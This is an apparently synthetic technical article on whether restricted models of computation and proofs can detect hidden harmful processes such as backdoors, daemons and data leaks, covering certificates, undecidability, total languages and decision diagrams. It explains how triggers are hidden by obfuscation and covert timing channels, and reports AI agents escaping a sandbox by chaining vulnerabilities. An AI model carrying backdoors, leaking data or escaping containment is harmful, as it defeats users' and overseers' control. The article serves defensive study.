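# Models of computation with built-in proofs of harmlessness, and whether they make hidden harmful processes detectable

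## Hidden processes, models of computation and built-in proofs

A hidden process is a potentially harmful part of a computation that its users do not know about. A program that contains one may pass every test and then misbehave on a single rare input, or give right answers for years while sending its users' data to someone else. Computer scientists have studied such programs since at least the early 1970s. AI safety researchers have the same worry about trained models, because training produces their computations, which people find very hard to read.

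One way to deal with the problem is to restrict the kind of program that anyone may run. A model of computation defines precisely what counts as a program and how it runs. Turing machines, for example, are the standard model of a general-purpose computer. Boolean circuits (fixed networks of logic gates) and decision trees (which reach an answer through a series of questions about the input) are much more limited. In some limited models, every program provably has a certain good property, comes with a proof, or is simple enough to check quickly. How much protection this gives depends on exactly what the proof establishes, and the restriction also excludes some useful programs.

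### Daemons, backdoors and leaks

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend), describes one kind of hidden process in *Open question*. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past, then relies on it for future ones. The search may turn up an agent with goals of its own, which predicts well only because it has worked out that the search selects good predictors. When conditions change, the agent may start to give whatever predictions help it at the user's expense. Such a hidden process, which performs its task only while doing so serves its own goals, is called a daemon. Christiano did not know whether daemons were a real problem, but the uncertainty was enough to worry him.

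A backdoor is a change to a program that makes it misbehave on particular inputs, called triggers, and behave normally on almost all others. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) define "almost all" precisely. Let f be the original function, g the altered one and t the trigger. The change is a valid backdoor at tolerance ε if g(t) ≠ f(t) but f and g disagree on a randomly drawn input with probability at most ε. In their setting an attacker inserts the backdoor deliberately, whereas a daemon can arise without anyone intending it.

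The oldest of the three kinds is the routine that leaks data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. If the service computes the wrong thing, the customer has the wrong output as evidence. If it instead passes the data to its owner, there is generally no sign of it. Lampson lists several ways to do this. The service can store the data and hand it over when its owner next calls it. More subtly, it can encode data in the bill it sends for its work, or vary how much it computes, reads and writes, so that another program on the same machine can read the message from changes in the system's speed. A leaking routine needs no trigger, and its answers may be correct on every input, so comparing them with the right answers will not reveal the leak.

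### One bad input among 2⁶⁴

Here is about the simplest backdoor possible. The program takes a 64-bit number and reports whether it is even:

```
even(x):
    if x = K:  answer "no"
    if the last bit of x is 0:  answer "yes"
    otherwise:  answer "no"
```

K is an even number that only the attacker knows. The program is right on every input except K. (Nobody would be hurt by a wrong answer about evenness, but the same trick works in a program that decides whether a password or a payment is valid.)

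There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all takes about 585 years, so a year of testing different inputs has roughly a 1 in 585 chance of hitting K. A thousand such machines could finish in seven months, but the attacker can switch to longer inputs, and every extra bit doubles the work. At 128 bits, a single machine would need around 10²² years.

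A billion tests a second is also optimistic. The developers of the Rust programming language have a test that runs through every 32-bit floating-point number. It takes about an hour, and they call it infeasible for any larger format. At that rate, testing every 64-bit number would take about 490,000 years.

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) made a similar calculation for a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing all 2⁵⁴ cases would have taken more than 10,000 years. Hardware that runs a billion tests a second can now finish in about seven months, but ten more bits of input would raise that to 585 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, so long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, and that the only hope is to look at its structure.

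A backdoor that causes an error on only one input in 10¹⁹ is still dangerous, because the attacker knows K and can supply it at will. A daemon might likewise behave well until it recognises an opportunity. Nobody will ever run into an accidental bug that rare, but the share of bad inputs is a very poor measure of the danger when something other than chance picks the input.

Anyone who reads the three lines above will spot the comparison with K at once, but an attacker could hide the trigger by having the program pass x through a one-way scrambling function and compare the result with a stored value. The reader would then see a suspicious branch but couldn't work out which input sets it off. In the discussion under *Open question*, Christiano gives the example of a model that kills everyone on receiving an edict signed by the pope, an input that is easy to recognise but hard to produce. Christiano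 suggests reaching inside the model, finding where it checks the signature, and seeing what it would do if the check succeeded. Obfuscation is meant to stop anyone from finding that place, by rewriting the program so that its behaviour stays the same but its workings become infeasible to recover.

### Checkers and certificates

Structure is much easier to examine when the model of computation keeps it simple. *The Capability-Tractability Tradeoff* describes how models that can compute more are generally harder to analyse. Turing machines are at one extreme, while finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory, can compute little but are easy to analyse.

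The even-number program shows how large the gain can be. Its specification, the exact statement of the property to prove, is that for every 64-bit x, the program answers "yes" if the last bit of x is 0 and "no" if it is 1. Suppose we restrict the model to programs that have no loops, no randomness and no memory of earlier runs, and that may read only the last bit of their input. A checker, the procedure that accepts or rejects programs, can scan the text to confirm that a program obeys these rules, and then run it on 0 and on 1. All inputs with the same last bit lead to the same computation, so the restriction cuts the number of cases that differ from 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, to two. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every one of finitely many inputs amounts to a proof, so these two runs are enough to prove that the program meets its specification.

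This checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a program that lacks the property. It rejects the backdoored program because comparing x with K requires reading all 64 bits. But the checker is not complete, meaning it doesn't accept every program that has the property. If an author fixes the backdoor by changing the first answer from "no" to "yes" but leaves the pointless comparison in, the checker still rejects the program, even though it is now correct on every input.

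The programmer could get that program accepted by attaching a certificate, which is finite evidence that a program has a property, in a form that a checker can verify by a procedure that always stops. Here the certificate could be a short proof with two cases. If x = K, the program answers "yes", which is correct because the last bit of K is 0. If x ≠ K, the remaining lines follow the specification word for word. A checker that verifies each step can accept the program without restricting it to the last bit. No valid proof exists for the backdoored version, because the claim is false.

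A certificate can also prove that a single answer is correct, which is less ambitious and often takes much less work. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) uses the problem of colouring the points of a network red and blue so that every link joins different colours. A program that answers "yes" can supply the colouring, and one that answers "no" can supply a loop with an odd number of links, which no one can colour that way. The user can verify either without trusting the program, so the check would catch a backdoor that produced a wrong answer, but not one that leaked information. The user relies on the checker instead, which is usually short but still has to be correct. Alkassar and colleagues admit that an earlier published version of one of their checkers left out a necessary test.

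### Three meanings of "built-in proof"

People use the idea of a built-in proof for three rather different arrangements.

A language can be designed so that the proof holds for every program written in it. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed a language in which every computation ends with a result. One of its rules is that a function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its own input, so the calls must eventually stop. Once the compiler accepts a program, nobody needs to prove separately that it will finish.

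Alternatively, each program can carry its own proof of safety, as in Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*. The host computer's owner publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The host needs to trust only its policy and a simple proof checker, not the supplier. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the altered code still obeys the policy.

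Alternatively, the class of programs may be so simple that a fast checker can decide whether a program is harmless without the author's help. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen ways of writing logical formulas by how compact they are and by which questions a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. For example, a formula might be true on exactly the inputs where a program misbehaves. If it is written as a list of alternatives, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0, or bit 5 is 1", finding an input that triggers the misbehavior is easy, because any alternative that doesn't contradict itself describes one. If it is written as a list of requirements that must all hold, no fast general method for finding such an input is known. Forms that make questions easier to answer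 tend to make formulas longer.

### Detecting, excluding and confining

Detecting a hidden process means finding one that is present. This can be done by flagging a program before anyone runs it or by flagging an input as a trigger when it arrives, and one can be much harder than the other. Christiano and colleagues chose to study flagging inputs because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown in 2022 how to plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can find from a complete description of the model alone. With either method, a search that finds nothing proves that no hidden process is present only if it was certain to find any that existed.

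Excluding a hidden process means proving that a program has none of a given kind. A sound checker does this whenever it accepts a program, but its rejections are much less informative. The last-bit checker gives the same rejection for the backdoored program and for the harmless one with the pointless comparison, so it keeps this kind of backdoor out without ever detecting one.

Confinement lets the hidden process exist but stops it from having effects. Lampson stressed that confinement constrains a run and is not a property of the program. Any program, once confined, should be unable to leak, even if it stops working as a result. Nobody has to understand the program, which is attractive, but someone has to find and block every channel out, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to list them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Confinement also doesn't help against `even`,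 because the harm is in the answer, which is the only thing the user wants to let out. For programs that compute the wrong thing, Lampson saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program.

### From "benign" to a formal property

The informal aim is a program that is benign, meaning free of hidden harmful processes. A checker can't test for that, because a proof needs an exact statement. Daemons are the hardest case. In the discussion of *Open question*, Christiano doubts that there will be a clean definition of "contains daemons" and then a proof that a particular circuit has none. One reply shows why with the example of a program that simulates any machine the user describes. If the user describes a scheming agent, the program will contain a scheming agent just by working properly.

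So each approach proves something narrower, which may be that the program always halts, that it stays within its own memory, or that its output does not depend on a secret. A harmful program can have these properties too. The backdoored `even` halts on every input and stays within its own memory, and a correct proof of either fact would leave K unchanged.

Whether a tool is "sound" or "complete" depends on the property it is meant to check. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* gives the example of a tool that wrongly reports a piece of code as unreachable. If the tool only warns programmers about bad style, this is a false alarm and the tool is incomplete. If a compiler uses the tool to delete unreachable code, the same mistake removes code the program needs, and the tool is unsound.

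This is why the first question to ask of any model with built-in proofs is what the proofs establish. The others are who supplies the proofs, how much work it takes to check them, and which programs the restriction excludes. The last question is easy to forget, but it matters because, as Meyer notes, a checker that rejects every program is sound. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) used the packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system, as an early trial of proof-carrying code. The answers for three of the examples above follow.

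| Example | What the proof establishes | Who supplies it | Cost of checking | What the restriction excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-bit programs | The answer is right on all 2⁶⁴ inputs | The checker | A scan of the text and two runs | Correct programs that read any other bit |
| Turner's language | Every computation ends with a result | The language's designer, once for all programs | A check of the text by the compiler | Some ordinary algorithms as usually written, such as Quicksort |
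| Necula and Lee's packet filters | The code obeys the host's safety policy | The author of each filter | 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per filter | Safe filters whose author cannot produce a proof |

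## General-purpose programs and languages in which every program halts

Programmers write most software in general-purpose languages such as C or Python, which can express any computation that a Turing machine can carry out. For these languages, no checker can correctly sort every program into harmless and harmful, even with the full source code and unlimited time, because no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. One response is to use a language in which every program stops. Such languages are more practical than they sound, but they leave unsolved the part of the problem that matters most for backdoors.

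### Why no checker can recognise every safe program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose there were such a procedure, `halts(p, x)`. Then anyone could write this program, which takes the text of another program as its input:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):  loop forever
    otherwise:  stop
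```

Now run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` predicts that it will stop, it loops forever, and if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever, it stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` can't exist. (Turing's original version was about whether a machine would ever print a particular symbol, as Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out. That is already very close to asking whether a program will ever do something forbidden.)

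Getting from halting to harm takes one more program. Pick a forbidden action, such as deleting the user's files, and let M be any program and w any input for it:

```
suspect():
    run M on w in a simulation, so that M has no outside effects
    delete the user's files
```

The program reaches its last line only if the simulation finishes, so `suspect` is safe exactly when M never halts on w. A checker that could decide whether any given program is safe could therefore decide whether any M halts on any w, by checking the corresponding `suspect` and reversing the answer. Turing's argument shows that no program can decide this, so no such checker can exist.

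Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues and gives an example in which M searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number. Nobody has proved it, although searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no exception. A program that deletes the files if M's search succeeds is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The program is short and readable, but certifying it would mean proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran such a program for up to a million steps and saw nothing wrong. A control program, which searched for a perfect square of at least one million, misbehaved at step 1,001.

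Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result beyond one forbidden action to properties that depend only on what a program does, meaning that two programs with the same behaviour either both have the property or both lack it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide which ones have it.

Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do damage without returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, therefore prove a version for the sequence of actions a program performs. Suppose the rules permit a program that runs forever and does nothing visible, and let q be any program they forbid. For any program M, we can build a new program that first simulates M invisibly and then behaves exactly like q. The new program is forbidden if M halts, because it then has q's behaviour,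 and permitted if M never halts, because it then does nothing visible. A procedure that could always decide whether a program is permitted would therefore solve the halting problem. If the rules forbid the silent program instead, the same argument works with a permitted q.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) notes that it is easy to check whether the source code contains a particular character. The theorem also does not cover a rule about the first thousand steps, which can be checked by running the program for that long.

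### What a certificate can and cannot confirm

Pérez-Acle proves that some safe programs have no certificate of safety that is easy to check, even if it may be hard to find. A checker therefore cannot recognize every safe program even when whoever wrote the program can supply a certificate. Pérez-Acle also shows that the details depend on the kind of rule.

In this analysis, a class of programs is confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the class and never accepts any other program, though it may run forever on the others. A class is confirmable exactly when every member has a certificate, because a procedure can try all possible certificates in order until one passes.

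A violation of a prohibition such as "never delete the user's files" can be confirmed by running the program until it deletes them, and the number of steps it took is the certificate. Compliance can't be confirmed in general. If every safe program had a certificate, then every `suspect` built from a never-halting M would have one. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by running M while searching for a certificate for `suspect`, because either M would halt or the search would find one.

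Confidentiality is harder to check, because nobody can confirm every case of compliance or every leak. Pérez-Acle considers a program that receives one secret bit and publishes a series of values, which must be the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. (An observer may not use the timing.) A program that runs M and then publishes the bit keeps the secret exactly when M never halts, so nobody can confirm compliance in general. Now suppose a program publishes "0" at once if the secret is 0, but runs M before publishing "0" if the secret is 1. This program leaks the secret exactly when M never halts, because it then publishes nothing if the secret is 1. Confirming the leak would therefore mean confirming that M never halts.

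Proving that a program eventually answers every input can require proving that another program, M, never halts, and so can proving that it doesn't. Given input n, a program might run M for n steps, then loop forever if M has halted and answer 0 otherwise. It answers every input exactly when M never halts. Another program might ignore its input, run M and then answer. It fails to answer exactly when M never halts.

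In general, evidence can confirm a fact about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events settles it, whatever the program does later. A requirement such as "publishes a signed statement before acting" can meet this test, and Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in that form where possible. "Contains no backdoor" is a claim about what a program never does, so no finite record of its behaviour can confirm it.

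One can also construct a safe program that a given sound checker will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and deletes the files if it finds one. A sound checker can't accept any certificate for this program, because the program would then find it and delete the files. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. It needs to contain only the checker's code plus a fixed amount of extra text. Pérez-Acle built examples for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra text was under 950 characters each time.

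Kang and Kim prove that even a very good AI model can't get around these limits by proposing likely attacks for a checker to test. If no procedure can decide which programs are unsafe, any such search with limited resources will find nothing wrong with infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the proposals are. Their example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that held its agents, but the agents escaped by chaining together previously unknown vulnerabilities. The case is a good example of how little a passed test establishes, but a weaker one of undecidability, because the sandbox was a finite system whose flaws could in principle have been found.

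### Deadlines

In practice nobody lets a program run forever. Suppose a rule covers only the first T steps. Every question about those steps is then decidable by running the program for T steps and watching. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem is about whether a clever checker could read the code and answer sooner. In the worst case it can't, at least not by much. Here is the program that defeats it:

```
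defy():
    run the checker on this program's own text, with budget T
    if the verdict is "safe":  delete the user's files
    otherwise:  stop
```

If the verdict arrives with some of the T steps left, it is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor on standard models of a computer. The program's text barely grows with T, because T appears in it only as a number, and doubling the number of digits roughly squares T. So the checking time can't be polynomial in the length of the program's text.

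Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole budget was right every time, while the other seven were wrong at every budget. Those seven included one that ran the program for half the budget, one that looked for the forbidden instruction in the text, and one that flipped a coin.

The theorem also deals with the objection that real computers are finite. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has done nothing forbidden after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever, so its safety is decidable. But a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of these programs. For a program with 100 bits of memory, a checker running a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years.

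For a single run and an action that a sandbox can block, checking a program in advance therefore takes about as long, in the worst case, as running it in the sandbox. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes give no answer or a wrong one.

### Admitting some safe programs

Declining to answer is often fine. A computer's owner doesn't need to recognise every safe program, only to let in the useful ones and keep out the harmful ones. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem describes when this is possible. Let O be the programs that the checker is obliged to admit, P all the programs that it may admit, and A those that it does admit. The aim is

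O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A checker that always reaches a verdict can achieve this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the checker may keep a program waiting indefinitely, a confirmable set is enough. The proof takes a few lines, because the programs that a checker admits form a set of the right kind, and any such set can serve as a checker's rule. The theorem is useful mainly because it frames the problem as whether the programs people need fit inside a class that a checker can recognise.

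Programs that only load a number and return it form a trivial class. Anyone can recognise them from their text, and they break none of the three rules above. The Linux kernel applies the same principle to much more useful programs. It accepts small extensions that its verifier can prove safe and rejects the rest.

Crude classes can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle enumerated every machine of a simple kind with three, four and five states, and admitted only those that contained no forbidden action. This rule admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines, but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. Under the corresponding rule for confidentiality, which admitted only machines that published nothing, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

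### How often the limit matters

None of these theorems implies that checking usually fails. To see how often it does, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a small register machine, split evenly among eleven lengths between 4 and 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of those that could be classified were unsafe. At every length, the median first violation among the unsafe programs came between steps 2 and 6.

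An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24 instructions. For the unsafe 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

The confidentiality test made one kind of error that longer runs didn't remove. With tests of 64 steps or more, between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs still looked like leaks, depending on the program's length. At the two long cut-offs Pérez-Acle examined in detail, 1,024 and 4,096 steps, all the misclassified programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

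Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises with adversarially chosen programs, not typical ones. This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about backdoors, because people who write backdoors choose programs that checkers will miss. Daemons are harder to classify. Nobody writes them on purpose, but training doesn't produce random strings of instructions either, so an experiment on such strings can't show how often training would produce a program that is hard to check.

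### Restrictions that help and restrictions that only seem to

Amer and colleagues instead look for conditions that make perfect checking possible. They consider a guard that reads a language model's output and either blocks it or lets it through. If the model can produce any string, a guard that makes no mistakes exists exactly when some procedure can decide which strings are forbidden. Such a procedure exists for a list of banned phrases but not for "programs that do harm when run".

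One restriction that does help is requiring every program to halt within a number of steps computable from its text. One can then decide whether a program does harm on a given input by running it on that input for that many steps.

Another option is to monitor programs as they run instead of judging them in advance. A monitor that checks every action before it happens can block the forbidden ones and allow everything else. Under such a monitor, `suspect` is harmless because the monitor blocks the deletion if the program ever reaches it, and nobody has to know whether M halts. This works only if the harmful actions are on a fixed list and all of them pass through the monitor. If the harm lies in the content of a message or file, each write may look ordinary, and the monitor again has to judge a string before anyone reads or runs it.

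Limiting the length of outputs ensures that a perfect guard exists, but does not show how to build one. There are only finitely many strings of up to, say, a thousand characters, so a table of the right verdicts exists, and a guard that consults it would be perfect. However, if the rule is undecidable, no procedure can produce the correct table for every length limit. Such a procedure would decide the rule for any string by producing the table for that string's length and looking the string up.

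Restricting the format of programs without restricting what they can compute doesn't help detect hidden harmful processes. Programmers can still write `suspect` in an approved layout, or from approved building blocks, as long as the blocks can express every computation. Randomness doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a coin-flipping checker were right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, someone could turn it into a deterministic checker that was always right by adding up the probabilities of its possible runs.

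### Total languages

A programming language is called total if every program written in it halts on every input. The simplest way to design one is to allow only bounded loops, where the program fixes the number of repetitions before the loop begins. Such a language allows "repeat n times" but not "repeat until something happens". A program without loops halts, and so does a loop that runs a halting program a fixed number of times, so the guarantee extends to loops inside loops. These programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. The usual definition of these functions gives a function's value at 0 directly and computes its value at n + 1 from n and its value at n, as with the factorial.

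Turner's language similarly lets a function call itself only on a smaller piece of its input. Two more rules exclude the other ways a program could fail to return a result. Every basic operation must return a result, even if that means defining 0/0 as 0. A data type also may not contain functions that take that same type as input, because such types would allow unlimited recursion.

Turner's language is much more powerful than bounded loops over numbers, because its functions can take other functions as inputs. It can express every function that can be proved to halt in ordinary first-order arithmetic. These include Ackermann's function, which grows too fast for any program made of bounded loops to compute.

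Two languages that can compute the same functions can't necessarily express the same algorithms. Turner found that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already fit the rules. Quicksort doesn't, but for each version of it there is a Treesort that makes the same comparisons. The fast way to compute xⁿ repeatedly halves n, which breaks the rule because n/2 isn't a piece of n in the required sense. If the function is given n as a list of binary digits, however, it can drop one digit per call. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor was harder to express naturally. As a last resort, which Turner called a sledgehammer, the program can carry a limit on the number of steps as an extra number and reduce it by one at each call. This works for any algorithm for which the programmer can compute such a limit.

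An operating system is supposed to keep running, so Turner separates ordinary data, which is finite, from "codata", which may go on forever. A program that produces codata must deliver each next item in finite time. Turner's later paper *Total Functional Programming* again requires this distinction.

The programs in a total language form a set that the admission theorem allows. A compiler can recognise them from their text, and each returns an output for every input, a requirement that no certificate could confirm for programs in general.

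### What total languages leave out

One program that always halts but can't be in a total language is the language's own interpreter. Suppose a total language L can do basic arithmetic and contains a program `run(p, x)`, which takes the text of any L program p and an input x and returns p's answer on x. Then L also contains this:

```
differ(p):
    answer run(p, p) + 1
```

When `differ` runs on its own text, its answer must equal `run(differ, differ) + 1`, which is its own answer plus one. No number equals itself plus one, so `run` can't be in L. A general-purpose language avoids the contradiction because `differ` applied to itself never returns an answer. *Instruction sequence processing operators* (2009) proves the same result for programs made of simple machine instructions. The proof relies on an instruction that duplicates the input, just as `differ` uses p twice.

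An interpreter for L always halts, because every program in L does, but it cannot be written in L. Adding the interpreter to L creates a larger total language that cannot express its own interpreter either, so no total language contains every program that always halts. Anyone who wants an interpreter for L must write it in another language and find another reason to trust it.

Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg, however, built what they called a self-interpreter for a total language, which surprised people who had assumed this was impossible. According to Mathematics and Computation's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), their definition of a self-interpreter is so loose that practically any total language with numbers and pairs has one. The argument above still holds for interpreters in the ordinary sense, which take any program's text and an input as plain data.

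A total program can also describe a computation that might never end, without carrying it out. McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* represents general recursive programs inside a total language by recording each recursive call as a request and leaving open how to execute it. The proof of halting then shows only that constructing the description halts. If something outside the language executes the requests without limit, that execution has all the problems of a general-purpose program.

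Total languages can also make programs longer. Blum's size theorem (1967) applies to any total language L that can define functions on the whole numbers. For any rate of growth, such as 2^(2^n), L can express some function whose shortest program in L is longer than its shortest program in a general-purpose language by at least that much. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) explains the theorem in plain words.

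Some functions have far shorter programs in a general-purpose language than in L, where every program halts. For a number k, list all L programs of up to 2^(2^k) characters and number them from 0. Define a function d that, on input i, runs program i on i and returns the result plus 1, or returns 0 if the list has no program i. Since d differs from each listed program i on input i, any L program for d must be longer than 2^(2^k) characters. Such a program exists, because d is nonzero on only finitely many inputs and L can store those values in a huge table. In a general-purpose language, a program for d needs only an interpreter for L, a few more lines and the digits of k, which for large k take fewer than k characters in total.

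The program is longer because it must contain the reason it halts. In a general-purpose language, the programmer can keep that reason separate or never work it out. The function d is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show how much longer ordinary programs become, though Turner's examples suggest that many hardly grow.

### What halting does not buy

Knowing that a program halts is useful for finding harm in a particular run. It is much less useful for finding a trigger, because a backdoored program can halt on every input, as the backdoored `even` does. How much a checker can decide depends on how many inputs it has to cover:

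| Programs allowed | Inputs to cover | Can a checker always decide whether harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|
| Any program | One | No |
| Programs in a total language | One | Yes, by running the program |
| Programs in a total language | All whole numbers | No |
| Programs in a total language | Finitely many | Yes, but the work can be infeasible |

With one input, the checker runs the program in a sandbox until it stops, which can take extremely long. Bounded loops can easily start with x = 1 and replace x by 2ˣ five times, producing a number with almost 20,000 digits. A program could count up to that number and only then delete the files. Such a program poses little threat, since it would take as long to do the harm as the checker would take to detect it. For Pérez-Acle's version of confidentiality, two runs are enough, one for each value of the secret bit.

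Even this fails once a language allows codata. A program that never stops producing output can simulate one more step of M before each item, and produce a forbidden item if M has just halted. Turner's rules allow this program because every item arrives in finite time, but deciding whether the forbidden item ever appears requires solving the halting problem.

With unlimited inputs, the problem returns without any codata:

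```
patient(n):
    run M on w for n steps, in a simulation
    if M has halted by then:  delete the user's files
    otherwise:  answer 0
```

This program halts on every input and needs only a loop with n repetitions, so it is primitive recursive. If M halts after a million steps, every n from a million upwards is a trigger, and if M never halts, there are no triggers. A checker that could decide whether some input triggers harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle uses essentially this construction to show that such a checker is impossible even when every program is assumed to halt. The difficulty now lies in finding the right input, rather than in the length of a single run as it did with `suspect`. As before, anyone who finds a trigger can prove that the program is harmful by running it, but no certificate system can cover all the harmless cases.

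If a program has finitely many possible inputs, a checker can be certain about it by running it on every one, but this can take too long, as with the 585 years for a 64-bit input. Pérez-Acle's 2ᵐ bound proves that some programs are infeasible to check, but those programs themselves run for an enormous number of steps. A typical backdoored program runs quickly on each input but has too many inputs to test. Nobody has found a fast method that always works for such programs, including Boolean circuits, or proved that none exists.

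## Decision diagrams

Finding a trigger in a Boolean circuit is hard in general. Suppose we attach a second circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the first gives a bad answer. Deciding whether any input makes the combined circuit output 1 is NP-complete. A proposed bad input is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

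Ordered binary decision diagrams are a more restricted way to compute functions of finitely many bits. In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, Bryant (1986) showed that the same question can be answered quickly and exactly for these diagrams, as can several harder ones. But some useful functions need enormous diagrams.

### Building a small diagram

Each node of a diagram tests one input bit. It has two arrows, one for 0 and one for 1, which lead to further tests or to a final answer. The bits must appear in the same order on every path, and no bit may appear twice on the same path.

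Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, builds one for a function of three bits. The function is 1 when x3 is 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 is 1. The starting point is a full decision tree, which asks about all three bits on every path and so has seven questions and eight answers. Three rules then shrink it. Merging identical answers leaves one 0 and one 1. Merging questions that ask about the same bit and lead to the same places removes two of the four questions about x3. Finally, a question is pointless if both its arrows lead to the same place, which removes one question about x3 and one about x2. Five of the original fifteen nodes remain, three questions and two answers:

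```
x1:  if 0, go to x2;   if 1, go to x3
x2:  if 0, answer 0;   if 1, go to x3
x3:  if 0, answer 0;   if 1, answer 1
```

For larger functions, the full tree would be far too big, so software starts with a small diagram for each input bit and combines these diagrams gate by gate through the circuit.

Bryant proved that, once the order of the questions is fixed, every function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. If 1 stands for "bad", the reduced diagram of a function with no bad inputs is therefore a single node labeled 0. In any other reduced diagram, every question can lead to a 1, so a bad input can be found by starting at the top and following any arrow that doesn't go straight to 0. This takes at most one step per input bit.

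Counting the bad inputs means working upwards from the answers. Half of the inputs that reach x3 go on to 1. For x2 the share is a quarter, because half go to 0 and the rest go to x3. For x1 it is half of a quarter plus half of a half, or 3/8, so three of the eight inputs give 1. Each node needs one small calculation, so the time grows linearly with the size of the diagram. (The formula that Bryant published in 1986 had a factor of 2 too many at each node. Adnan Darwiche pointed this out in 2001.)

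### Finding the 64-bit trigger

Two reduced diagrams with the same variable order compute the same function only if they are identical, so a program can check whether they do by comparing them node by node from the top. If they differ, a similar walk produces a third diagram that outputs 1 on exactly the inputs where the first two give different results. The program takes a pair of nodes, one from each diagram, and follows the 0 arrows, then the 1 arrows. It records each pair so that it never handles the same one twice, and the number of pairs is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes.

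The diagram of a correct `even` program has three nodes, one that tests the last bit and two for the answers. The diagram of the backdoored program, which is wrong only when x = K, has 66. It tests the last bit and, if that is 0, compares the other 63 bits with those of K one at a time. Any mismatch leads to "yes", and a complete match leads to "no".

Comparing the two involves at most 198 pairs of nodes. The resulting diagram is a chain of 64 questions with a single path to 1, and the arrows along that path give K. Each question halves the share of inputs still on the path, so exactly one input out of 2⁶⁴ reaches 1.

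Obscuring the program wouldn't help the attacker once the diagram exists, because every program with the same behaviour has the same reduced diagram.

### When there is no reference version

Most programs have no second, trusted version to compare against. The user can still state a property, build a diagram of the inputs that would violate it, and search that diagram. Whether this finds the trigger depends on the property. "Odd numbers always get the answer no" is true of the backdoored program because K is even, so checking it does not reveal the trigger. "The answer depends only on the last bit" fails immediately, because a reduced diagram tests a bit only if the answer depends on it, and the backdoored program's diagram tests all 64.

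Counting the program's "yes" answers can also reveal the backdoor. Exactly half of all 64-bit numbers are even, so the program should answer "yes" 2⁶³ times, and the backdoored version does so one time fewer. But an attacker could restore the total by making the program answer "yes" to one odd number. In *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, Thornton (2026) studies a method that compares circuits using a few summary numbers of roughly this kind. A mismatch in any of these numbers proves that the circuits differ, but if they all match, that is only evidence that the circuits are the same.

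Querying a decision diagram can't identify harmful behavior unless someone can say which of the program's answers are bad. For example, the diagram for a loan approval program might contain one long path that approves a single applicant number whatever the other details are. Anyone can find the path, but the diagram doesn't show whether it is a backdoor or a legitimate exception. The diagram also records only the program's answers, so it can't reveal a leak through timing.

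### The order of the questions

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it asks about the bits. Bryant gives the function

(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or (x5 and x6),

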